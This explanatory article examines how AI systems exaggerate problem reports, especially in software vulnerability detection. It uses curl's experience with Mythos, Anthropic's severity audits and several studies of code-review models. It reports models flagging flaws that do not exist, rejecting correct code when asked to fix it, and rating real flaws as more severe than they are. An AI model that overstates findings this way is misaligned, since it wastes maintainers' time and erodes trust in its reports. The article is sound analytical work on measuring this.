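# Threat Inflation and Exaggerated Problem Reports by AI Systems

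## What counts as an exaggerated problem report

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. The term comes from the study of foreign policy, where it refers to overstated accounts of hostile governments and armed groups, but it also describes a fault in the output of AI systems. These systems now search program code for security flaws, medical images for signs of illness and payments for signs of crime. They produce many problem reports, which are outputs that flag something as wrong. Some of these reports describe problems that do not exist, and others rate real problems as worse than they are. The overstatements may be random errors, which cancel out over many reports, or a systematic bias that arises from incentives tied to usage, revenue or approval.

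On 6 May 2026, the curl project, which maintains a free tool and code library for transferring data over networks, received a report listing five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Someone had searched curl's code with Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had at that point given only to selected organisations. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the project's security team spent several hours on the five and confirmed only one, which it graded as low in severity. Three were false positives because they pointed to shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the team deemed the last "just a bug". The report as a whole described about twenty bugs, almost all of them real, but it overstated how many were security vulnerabilities.

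Calling four of those five entries exaggerated requires a standard other than their readers' annoyance. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, developed one while examining the US government's case for invading Iraq. Threat assessments normally involve some ambiguity, and an assessor who settles on the gloomier end of the plausible range is merely conservative. Inflation begins with claims that "go beyond the range of ambiguity that disinterested experts would credit as plausible". Kaufmann also accepts three other signs of inflation: a consistent run of worst-case assertions on largely unrelated matters, a double standard in weighing evidence, and circular argument, as when officials inferred that Iraq had weapons from its hostile intentions and inferred those intentions from the weapons.

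The standard applies to software with little change. A problem report is exaggerated if it claims more than disinterested experts with the same evidence would accept. Under this definition, a reviewer who sees only one file, and could not know that another file blocks the attack, has made an error but has not exaggerated, provided the report says that only one file was reviewed. It would be a double standard to count every missing safety check as evidence of a flaw but never count an existing check as evidence against one.

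The four marks in this definition describe the claims themselves, not the motives behind them, so calling a model's output exaggerated doesn't assume that the model wants anything. Kaufmann argues that officials in the Iraq case chose assessments for their political usefulness, but scholars still dispute the causes of threat inflation. An edited volume by Thrall and others compares four competing explanations (realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism).

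The word "disinterested" is harder to apply, because the experts who judge a software report are usually the code's maintainers, who have their own reasons to prefer a short list of vulnerabilities. The curl project assigns its own entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, counts it as an advantage that the project need not involve any outsider. The confirmation rate, the share of submitted vulnerability reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities, is therefore a proxy for the judgment of neutral experts, though often the only one available.

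### Invented, misclassified and inflated

Curl's team first decides whether an issue is a security problem and, if so, grades its severity as low, medium, high or critical. A report can be wrong about either, or it can describe an issue that does not exist.

Suppose a small program resizes photographs. An invented finding would be a report that an oversized file makes the program write past the end of its memory, when the preceding line of code rejects oversized files. A misclassified finding is a real defect reported as the wrong kind of problem. For example, the program stops with an error when its owner types a negative width, and this is reported as a vulnerability even though no attacker gains anything from it. Severity inflation means rating a correctly classified problem as more serious than it is. An example would be a critical rating for a genuine but minor leak that lets another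 user of the same computer read the names of recently resized photographs.

Some real cases are harder to classify. Curl's three false positives described behaviour that existed, but they still belong with the invented findings because a documented limit that programmers are expected to respect is not a defect.

A report can also misstate the kind of problem without inflating its severity. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November 2026 an automated message from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source code, disclosed 45 vulnerabilities to curl. It graded one as medium and 44 as low, and listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs. With 44 of the 45 at the lowest grade, there was almost no room for severity inflation, but many of them could still have been ordinary bugs misclassified as vulnerabilities.

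Older tools raised false alarms too. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, trace a conventional false positive to a rule that is too broad or a tool that lacks context. A language model's false report, by contrast, imitates the form of careful reasoning, with a plausible path from input to damage. A reader cannot dismiss it at a glance, so it takes more work to refute than a conventional false positive, even if the two are equally wrong.

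### Base rate and precision

Most of a detector's reports can be false even if it isn't biased toward raising alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 functions (the small units that make up a program) contain a flaw, and that a detector catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 18 flawed functions and 49 sound ones.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
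| Flawed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 reports are true, so the detector's precision, the share of its reports that are true, is 27%. The base rate, the share of examined functions that are flawed, is 2%. The detector misses 10% of flawed functions and wrongly reports 5% of sound ones, so if anything it leans slightly toward under-reporting. False reports still outnumber true ones because there are 49 sound functions for every flawed one.

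In practice the base rate can be much lower. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives one vulnerability in every 500 functions as an example for C code by experienced programmers. At that rate, the same detector run over 10,000 functions would produce 18 true reports and 499 false ones, a precision of about 3.5%. The study favors precision over accuracy as a measure, and the table shows why. The detector is right about 949 of 1,000 functions, but a detector that never reported anything would be right about 980. Detectors older than the current language models had the same problem. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) found that four of them produced a high number of false positives on realistic data, even after training on such data.

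Low precision or a low confirmation rate therefore does not prove exaggeration, because an even-handed detector may produce the same result when flaws are rare.

### When reporting pays

Whoever suspects a flaw must decide how sure to be before reporting it. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, G the reporter's gain from a report that stands, and C the reporter's cost from one that fails. The expected return is pG − (1 − p)C. It is positive when pG exceeds (1 − p)C, and rearranging gives the reporting threshold:

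p > C / (C + G)

If the loss from a failed report equals the gain from a good one, the threshold is one half, so a report is worth sending only if the problem is more likely real than not. If the loss is a hundredth of the gain, the threshold drops to about 1%. As C approaches zero, almost any suspicion is worth sending. The curl project faced a similar situation when it paid for reports. Ding and colleagues report that valid submissions had fallen to around 5% by mid-2025 and that the payments ended the following January.

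A low threshold can still be right. The formula so far leaves out the harm an unreported flaw may do. If that loss is L, reporting beats silence when p exceeds C / (C + G + L). With C and G both at 1 and L at 18, the threshold is 5%, and nineteen false alarms for each real flaw would then be acceptable. Legal penalties for missed cases but not for false alarms lower the threshold in the same way.

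Some researchers build this preference into their scoring. *Featherweight Assisted Vulnerability Discovery* (2022) quotes the view that false reports may add to the workload, but missing a vulnerable function is "costly and unacceptable". Researchers who hold this view use the F2 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of flawed functions that the detector catches) and gives recall more weight. The detector in the table, with 27% precision and 90% recall, has an F2 score of 0.61. A more cautious detector with 90% precision and 27% recall would score 0.31. Both would score 0.41 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

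C in the formula is the reporter's cost, but it was curl's team that spent hours on the five findings. A threshold that suits the reporter can be far too low once the reader's time is counted. This is a reason to object to large numbers of weak reports, though possibly none of them is exaggerated.

Whether a report exaggerates depends on its wording, while the threshold determines whether to report at all. A suspicion with a 5% chance of being true may well deserve a report that gives that probability and calls the suspicion untested. Labeling the same suspicion "confirmed" makes a claim that no disinterested expert would accept. If the detector in the table assigns a probability of 27% to each of its 67 reports, readers will expect 18 real flaws and find 18. If it assigns 90% to each, they will expect about 60 and still find 18. The gap of about 42 is exaggeration, and the base rate does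 not excuse it, because 27% was the accurate probability.

### Three tests for a systematic lean

A single exaggerated report may be an accident. Exaggeration is systematic when errors overstate problems on average across many reports. To establish this, an observer needs to show that the tendency to overstate holds across all ratings, that it changes when the incentive changes but the cases stay the same, and that it remains after correcting for the base rate and for how the checked reports were selected.

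"All ratings" has to include the low ones. A reviewer who rechecks only the findings that a model graded critical can move them in one direction, down, and will discover inflation even in a model whose errors are perfectly balanced. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, avoided this trap. They took more than 700 small programming tasks, paired a correct solution to each with a faulty one, and asked five models whether the code met the stated requirement, without running it. On one set of tasks, MBPP, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct solutions and passed only 3.7% of the faulty ones, a clear lean toward finding fault. Mistral-Small-3.1, on a set called QuixBugs, went wrong on 40% of the correct solutions and 40% of the faulty ones. That is a worse reviewer with no lean at all. (All five models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the figures illustrate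 the test better than they describe current systems.)

The choice of material also matters. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that language models systematically underrated the correctness of human-written code but tended to overrate code from other language models. A tendency to exaggerate problems in human-written code might therefore shrink or even reverse when a model wrote the code.

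The test of changed incentives comes from the study of foreign policy, where one way to explain threat inflation is to look at who benefits from it. A Cato Institute chapter on US policy argues that American power concentrates the benefits of expansive policies, which creates interests that inflate threats to promote themselves. If a similar explanation holds for AI systems, overstatement should rise and fall with the benefit even when the code stays the same. The test has to include the stated probabilities and grades as well as the number of reports, because a larger reward for true findings can lower the threshold for reporting without making any report less honest.

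Jin and Chen come close to such a test. They kept the code fixed and changed the request. GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct MBPP solutions when asked only for a verdict, 74.1% when it also had to give reasons, and 87.9% when it had to propose a fix for whatever it rejected. Wrongful rejections rose from 184 with the verdict-only request to 451 with the request for a fix, which could have caught at most the 19 faulty solutions that GPT-4o had passed before. That is at least 14 extra false alarms for each fault caught, which might be worthwhile for pacemaker software but not for most other software. However, on another set of tasks, Mistral-Small-3.1 rejected slightly fewer correct solutions when it had to explain itself. The experiment shows that a model's lean toward rejection can change while the code stays the same, but it didn't test whether money or approval would change it.

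The hardest part is correcting for which reports were checked, because maintainers never get to many of them. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, classified 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, including 396 in which an AI system had found the bug. Maintainers had confirmed 25.51% of the 396 and reached no verdict on 62.37%. Of the reports they had decided, 67.79% were valid. For reports without known AI involvement, maintainers had confirmed 29.24% of all reports and 51.28% of decided ones, so the AI discoveries look worse by the first measure and much better by the second. The true share of valid reports among the 396 would be about 26% if every undecided report proved false, and about 88% if every one proved valid.

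The gap narrows somewhat when reports are compared within the same project and quarter. Maintainers still confirmed AI discoveries 10.92 percentage points less often, but among decided reports the gap was 3.73 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Maintainers also took fewer actions on AI reports, which suggests that some went unconfirmed because they received less attention. The corpus cannot show whether reports overstated severity, since a "valid" verdict means only that the bug is real.

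Differences in how problems were found also distort the comparison. About half of the AI discoveries came from reading source code, whereas two thirds of the reports without known AI involvement came from people who had run into trouble while using the software. Across the whole corpus, maintainers upheld 79.13% of decided reports that began with source code and 45.43% of those that began with ordinary use. Part of the AI discoveries' apparent advantage among decided reports may therefore come from the search method, regardless of whether a person or an AI used it.

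## How a language model reports a flaw that is not there

A report that an oversized photograph makes a program write past the end of its memory is correct only if several claims are all true. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues split a typical claim of memory corruption into four conditions: an outsider can supply the data, the data reaches a dangerous operation without meeting an effective check, that operation can run under realistic circumstances, and the memory set aside is too small for the data. Programmers call the dangerous operation the "sink" and the place where outside data enters the program the "source". A model that looks for vulnerabilities has to find both and trace the path between them.

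One mistake along that path can produce an invented finding. Suppose a model judges each of the four conditions correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction. In a sound program where a single check blocks the attack, the model raises a false alarm if it gets that check wrong and the other three conditions right, which happens about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). In a flawed program all four conditions hold, so a mistake about any of them makes the model miss the flaw, which happens about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If a model's false alarm rate on sound programs is higher than its miss rate on flawed ones, it is therefore probably biased toward reporting flaws.

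### Choosing the source and the sink

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran eleven tools on 24 open-source projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the Java server Jenkins. Five of the tools use a language model within a fixed analysis procedure. Two, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are general coding agents that open files and run commands. The other four are conventional scanners without a language model. The study first appeared in January 2026, and a later version added GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the first half of that year. Of the 6,442 warnings in the sample, 5,896 (92%) were false.

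The tools that issued the most warnings dominate that figure, and the rates for single tools vary widely:

| Tool | Language model | False warnings, C and C++ | False warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 9% (2 of 22) | 32% (7 of 22) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (40 of 54) | 82% (63 of 77) |
| RepoAudit | GPT-5.4 | 95% | not applicable |
| IRIS | GPT-5.4 | not applicable | 79% |
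| INFERROI | GPT-5.4 | not applicable | 96% |
| CodeQL | none | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | none | 100% | 93% |

Codex also did most of the labelling, so it was in effect judging its own warnings. The researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five warnings for each combination of tool, project and verdict. The sample included all 44 of Codex's own warnings, so self-labelling probably doesn't explain its good result.

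In 63% of the false warnings, the error came at the first step, when the tool picked a harmless place in the code as a source, a sink or some other point that matters for security. For example, IRIS, which asks a model to label the functions in a Java project as possible sources or sinks, marked `Map.put()`, an everyday command that stores a value in a lookup table, as dangerous. In another case, a model reported that a variable called `new` might point to nothing. It was an ordinary variable, but in C++ the word `new` reserves fresh memory. Ding and colleagues trace such mistakes to learned associations with names. They cite a 2025 experiment in which renaming the variables changed a model's verdict, although the program behaved exactly as before.

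The 63% probably overstates how common this error is in current systems. IRIS running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced 1,640 of the 3,734 cases, and without them the share is 52%. When IRIS ran on GPT-5.4 instead, it issued 268 warnings rather than about 2,800, and the false share fell from 98% to 79%. RepoAudit did not improve with the newer model. The 63% also depends on the counting method. Li and colleagues gave each false warning a single cause and checked for a wrongly chosen point first, so they counted a warning under that cause even if it also rested on missing context.

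### Code outside the model's view

Another 15% of the false warnings, and 19% of Claude Code's, arose because the tool missed context from other functions. One of these warnings was about a supposed memory leak in Linux. A function called `create_cache` reserves a block of memory and, if a later step fails, returns without releasing it. Anyone who read only that function would see a leak. But the function that calls it responds to the failure by starting a clean-up routine that releases the block. Claude Code could have opened the calling function, since an agent can read any file in the project, but it reported the leak without tracing the failure that far.

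*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 received a plain prompt with a single file from a small web program. The program built a file name using a value from a helper class defined in another file. The helper class always returned the word "bar", but the model treated the value as something a visitor controls and reported that a visitor could reach files outside the permitted folder.

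Conventional scanners also assume the worst as a rule. On gpac, a multimedia project, CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about pointers that might be empty. Of these, 4,827 arose because the project's functions guarantee a usable pointer by convention, so callers omit the check. A tool that matches the pattern "returned pointer not checked" cannot take that convention into account.

A model that lacks context could in principle assume safety as readily as danger. The models in the cases above all assumed danger, but these cases are examples of false alarms, so they would not include a model that assumed safety.

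### A branch that never runs

Sometimes a model has everything it needs and still gets the answer wrong. Xiong and Zhang had models judge which alerts from four conventional scanners described real flaws. Most of their material came from the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of 2,740 small Java programs. Of these, 1,325 contain no real flaw, but 1,303 of those were flagged by at least one scanner.

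One alert concerned SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor enters text that the program then passes to its database as part of a command. The program reads a value from a cookie, which a visitor can alter, and stores it as `param`. A second variable, `bar`, goes into the database command. What `bar` contains depends on a condition:

(7 × 18) + 106 > 200

The attack works only if the condition is false, because `bar` then receives `param` instead of the fixed text "This_should_always_happen". But 7 × 18 + 106 is 232, so the condition is always true and no visitor's text reaches the database.

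Claude Sonnet 4, given a plain prompt, reported an injection because `bar` could come from the cookie. When run inside SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model open files and run commands over several turns, the same model calculated the sum in Python, got 232 and dismissed the alert. The arithmetic is easy for any model of that generation, but with the plain prompt the model gave a verdict without doing it.

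Such calculations explain only part of the agent's advantage. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 sound programs that the plain prompt had flagged and the agent had cleared. The agent ran a short Python command for 39 of them, but for 131 it opened at least one other file, such as a helper class or configuration file.

They tried three agent frameworks with each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 date from May and August 2025. The figures give the share of sound programs that each combination still called vulnerable:

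| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

A filter can keep fewer false alarms simply by dismissing more of all reports, including those of real flaws. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws on which it completed a run, or 22%, and on this benchmark it was more likely to dismiss a real flaw than to keep a false alarm. The rate varied by type of flaw, from about 1% for SQL injection to 77% for weak cryptography.

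In a smaller test, Xiong and Zhang tried Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 scanner alerts from five C and C++ projects, using code from early 2026, well after the model's training data ended. Two raters judged 28 of the alerts real and 22 false. With a plain prompt, the model dismissed only 8 of the false alerts and one of the real ones, so its mistakes leaned strongly toward alarm. In SWE-agent, it dismissed 21 of the false alerts and one real one. When the plain prompt also included the files the agent had opened, the model again dismissed only 8 false alerts, so the improvement came from gathering and checking evidence in steps, not from the extra text. Fifty alerts are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, but the difference between 8 and 21 is unlikely to be due to chance.

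Extra steps can also lead a model to report flaws that aren't there. In a comparison limited to sound programs, SWE-agent running DeepSeek Chat flagged 145 that the plain prompt had cleared. The agent had been given one alert to verify, but in these cases it looked for other problems too. In a program that properly encoded its output against the attack named in the alert, it reported error messages visible to visitors, missing cookie settings and an unhandled exception. Some of these may be real but minor weaknesses, in which case the agent misclassified them rather than inventing them. Judging by the overall rates, the agent also cleared roughly 120 programs that the plain prompt had flagged.

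Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 made a related mistake. In 12 of 47 failed cases on weak cryptography, they reported an outdated encryption method in code that never ran. In other cases, they counted a missing protective cookie setting as a vulnerability without trying to construct an attack. Xiong and Zhang call this overly conservative threat modelling. It is one of the clearest sources of bias toward over-reporting, because assuming the worst about an attacker can add alarms but never remove them.

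### What the request presupposes

The wording of a request can also lead a model to report flaws that are not there. Jin and Chen (2026) found that GPT-4o rejects more correct code when it must explain itself and propose a fix. An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), describes a similar test on three models, using only correct solutions. On the HumanEval set, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% when it had to explain and repair.

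GPT-4o's acceptance of correct solutions fell the most. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 59.1% with the simplest prompt to 53.0% with the longest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 78.0% to 67.0%. On another set of tasks, Claude accepted 66.1% of correct solutions when it had to explain its verdict and 56.9% when it did not. All three models had been released by early 2025. Jin and Chen attribute the drop to the request for a repair, which makes sense only if something is broken. They also tried a prompt that asked the model to summarize what the program should do, summarize what it does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval rose to 85.4%. That increase does not show that the prompt makes the model a better reviewer. Every solution in the experiment was correct, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

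In an experiment from June 2026, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (*Words Speak Louder Than Code*) gave eight models 435 flawed C and C++ functions and 435 sound counterparts, each with different introductions. According to one introduction, an automated analysis had marked the code safe; according to another, it had marked the code vulnerable. When the label was "vulnerable" rather than "safe", the share of flawed functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged rose by 28 percentage points, but the share of sound functions it flagged rose by 32. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these shares moved by 4 and 5 points. For GPT-5.2, they fell by 9 and 11 points.

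Changing the stated stakes had a more uniform effect. One introduction warned that a missed flaw could lead to a security breach, and another said that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly. All eight models detected more flaws after the warning, but false alarms also increased. For GPT-5.2, both rates rose by about 22 percentage points.

The wording changed how readily the models reported flaws, but it did not make them better at telling flawed code from sound code. When the experiment varied the supposed author of the code, precision stayed between 49% and 55%. Half of the functions were flawed, so flagging at random would have achieved about 50%. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw, so when the code was flawed, these correct verdicts were close to lucky guesses.

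Compared with a neutral request, the warning about a breach changed the detection rate by less than a point on average, while the reassuring version lowered it by about 25 points. These models therefore respond to a neutral request to say whether code is safe or vulnerable in roughly the same way as they respond to an explicit warning. Testing only alarming language would misleadingly suggest that wording hardly matters.

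### From a weak alert to a confident report

The last step is writing the report. Vulnerability reports usually contain a summary, a path from input to damage and a statement of impact, and language models are trained on many of them. Ding and colleagues argue that when a model lacks a piece of the path, it fills the gap with whatever usually appears there. The report can then trace a real data flow into a function call that does not exist. They describe the same process for scanner output, in which weak alerts are "laundered through fluent language" into confident reports. The scanner's low confidence is left out because the standard format has no obvious place for it. Agents may also call a tool with the wrong settings or misread its output, and then cite the tool as confirmation.

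This account is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and on studies of models from 2024 and earlier, and newer experiments contradict part of it. In *Sifting the Noise*, models given plain prompts received scanner alerts on 98% of the sound programs and rejected most of the false alerts. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested the effect of false alarms directly in October 2026, with eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 code audits. They attached notes to C and C++ functions in the style of an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others falsely claimed that a necessary check was missing or present. The false claims that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it.

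Shahriar and colleagues' label had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Liu and Gao's false alarms did little harm. This is probably because a model can check a claim like "the length check before this copy is missing" against the code, but "marked vulnerable" gives it nothing specific to look for. A model is therefore most likely to turn a weak alert into confident prose when the alert is vague, or when it is asked to write the alert up without being asked whether it is true.

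Asking a model to reconsider does not reliably prevent false alarms. In a preliminary trial on 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, Liu and Gao had DeepSeek's chat model reconsider its verdicts in light of the concerns it had raised. The model changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes wrongly flagged a repaired function as flawed.

Ding and colleagues propose a Deductive Coverage Score, the share of a flaw's necessary conditions for which a report offers concrete evidence, such as a line of code or an input that triggers the flaw. Suppose a report on the photograph program cites the line that reads the file and shows that a visitor can supply one, and also cites an input that makes the copying operation run. If it offers no evidence on whether an earlier check stops oversized files or on how much memory the program reserves, it covers two of the four conditions and scores 0.5.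 However, the score only counts whether evidence is present, so an invented line number would raise it until someone checked the file.

### Mistakes that hide flaws

Several of the weaknesses that produce false reports also cause a model to miss real flaws. In the Linux example, Claude Code overlooked a later release of memory and reported a leak that did not exist. In ImageMagick, an image-processing program, it missed a real leak. A function reserved memory at line 2770 and could return early at line 2785, and Claude Code treated this as safe because of a release at line 2831, which the program never reaches after the early return. Errors about the order in which code runs can produce both false reports and missed flaws, and of all the causes here they come closest to random error.

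Unfamiliar function names, by contrast, mostly lead the tools to miss real flaws. Li and colleagues also tested the tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. One was a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines, where a project-specific function, `nlmsg_new`, reserved the memory. Codex and Claude Code both searched the file for likely function names but overlooked this one and missed the leak. When the researchers gave the tools a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, Codex's detection rate for leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%.

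False reassurance has a similar effect. In Liu and Gao's study, notes that falsely claimed a check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, and the models disputed these notes far less often than they disputed false alarms. A tool's false all-clear therefore does more damage than its false warning, whereas one would expect the opposite if the models had a general bias toward alarm.

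Comparing the two general agents gives a rough idea of how many false warnings are avoidable. Of the 110 known C and C++ flaws, Codex missed 44 and Claude Code missed 45. On the live C and C++ projects, Codex issued 2 false warnings and Claude Code issued 40. The comparison is loose because the agents run on different models and the known flaws and live projects are separate collections, but Claude Code's additional false warnings did not come with better detection in these languages. In Java they may have, since Claude Code found 127 of 155 known flaws and Codex found 99. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in false warnings to Claude Code often reporting a suspicious place before confirming that data could actually flow there. Over the 24 projects, Claude Code ran 2,702 commands and Codex ran 1,415, but Claude Code issued three times as many warnings, so it ran fewer commands per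 warning.

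## Real flaws rated as worse than they are

A report can describe a real defect and still exaggerate its severity. After finding a flaw in a program, a model has to judge whether an attacker could gain anything from it and how much harm would follow. Both judgments depend on facts that the code often doesn't contain, such as who runs the program and where its input comes from.

### How a flaw gets its grade

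A bug is any fault in a program. It is also a vulnerability if it lets someone do what the program is supposed to prevent, such as reading another user's files. Which bugs count as vulnerabilities depends on the project's threat model, meaning the attackers and kinds of misuse the project commits to withstand. The label matters to maintainers because vulnerabilities take more work than ordinary bugs, which only need a fix. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team also has to assess a vulnerability's importance, work out when it entered the code and write a detailed public advisory.

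The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) describes its three groups of inputs: base metrics for a flaw's fixed traits, temporal metrics for traits that change over time, and environmental metrics for the setting in which a particular user runs the software. In version 3.1, the base score depends on eight judgments: the attacker's route to the program, the difficulty of the attack, the access rights it needs, whether a victim has to do something, whether the damage spreads to other components, and the harm to each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 are high, and scores from 9.0 are critical.

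Suppose a photograph from the internet can make the resizing program write past the end of its memory. The attack is easy and needs no account, but the victim has to open the file. If the attacker can use the faulty write to run their own code, all three kinds of harm are rated high. The formula adds 2.84 for ease of attack to 5.87 for impact and rounds up to 8.8, a high score. If the program just crashes, only availability suffers, so the impact term falls to 3.60 and the score to 6.5, which is medium. A report that wrongly assumes the attacker can run code would therefore rate a medium flaw as high.

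*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. A specially made video causes FFmpeg to write a few bytes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical because they expected it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

Two flaws that look almost identical in the code can differ in severity because of their context. A public dashboard by Anthropic (2026) lists one flaw in OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, and another in Asterisk, which runs telephone systems. In both, the program copies data into a fixed-size block of memory without limiting the data's length. The OpenSC flaw is rated low and the Asterisk flaw critical. The mistake occurs in OpenSC while it reads a settings profile, and in Asterisk while it handles a message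 that can arrive over the network.

A severity score does not tell an organisation what to do. For that purpose, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers four questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much technical damage it does, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. A decision tree then assigns one of four categories:

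- **Track:** monitor the flaw and defer action.
- **Track\*:** monitor it more closely.
- **Attend:** take some action, such as reducing exposure.
- **Act:** fix or isolate it immediately.

The same flaw may call for Act at a power plant and Track at a leisure centre.

### Four older models and the decision tree

Al Haddad and colleagues tested whether language models could answer the four SSVC questions. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 384 real vulnerabilities that CISA had already annotated. They used twelve styles of prompt and three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), and repeated each request three times, making 165,888 queries in total. The models answered only the four questions, and a program then applied the decision tree. CISA's records don't answer the question about mission and wellbeing, so the researchers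 set a level for each organisation themselves.

All four models overstated urgency more often than they understated it. Three of them produced more overly urgent results than correct ones. The fourth, Gemini, produced about 22,200 correct results and 11,900 overly urgent ones out of 41,472, which leaves at most about 7,400 that were not urgent enough.

These counts don't establish a bias toward alarm, because most of the vulnerabilities belonged in Track, the least urgent category, where the only possible error is to rate them too urgent. Suppose 70 of 100 vulnerabilities belong in Track, 15 in Track\*, 10 in Attend and 5 in Act. Someone who chose categories by rolling a four-sided die would on average rate 62.5 of them too urgent and 12.5 not urgent enough. The models did little better than chance, scoring between 0.06 and 0.10 for the power plant on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement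 and 1 means perfect agreement.

The overall mix of categories is more informative. For the power plant, every model except Gemini put too many vulnerabilities in Attend and Act, in some cases more than in the two lower categories combined. These models exaggerated on average, but the reason is unclear, since random guessing would also put half of all cases in Attend and Act. The models may have been biased toward caution, or they may have lacked information about how rare urgent cases are. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest risk-averse habits or training data that overrepresented serious flaws, but they did not test either explanation. All four models were inexpensive and released between March 2024 and January 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

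### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos, a much stronger model, had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May and produced 23,019 findings, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of these severe ratings, with Anthropic checking a small number.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share of 1,752 |
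|---|---|---|
| Not a valid finding | 165 | 9.4% |
| Valid, but below high severity | 493 | 28.1% |
| Valid, high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Reviewers downgraded 31% of the valid findings that Mythos had rated severe. Among all the findings it rated severe, inflated severity was three times as common as an invalid finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also uses a broad definition of "valid" that includes "won't fix" findings, where the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to address it, for instance because it lies outside the project's threat model. A maintainer might call some of the 1,587 valid findings ordinary bugs.

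An earlier check found much closer agreement. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors who reviewed 198 vulnerability reports had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and come within one level in 98%. Exact agreement on the valid findings in May was at most 69%, because the May count of downgrades leaves out changes from critical to high, which the April figure counts as disagreements. A sample of 198 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

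The April reports had passed through several filters. After each search, Carlini and colleagues gave the report to another copy of Mythos and asked whether the bug was "real and interesting", to remove valid but minor problems. They then sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers. Most of the findings they describe were memory errors, which an automatic checker can confirm. The May findings may have been more varied and included more flaws whose severity depends on how people use the software.

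A later table on Anthropic's dashboard points to another filter, which operates after the review. It compares ratings by Claude models, including Mythos, with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings as of 2 November 2026:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
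| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases and are within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as in April. But the table shows only 57 findings downgraded from high or critical to medium or low, while reviewers had already downgraded 493 this way by May, so more than 400 are missing from the table. Anthropic's own reviews, withdrawn duplicates and later revisions may account for some of them.

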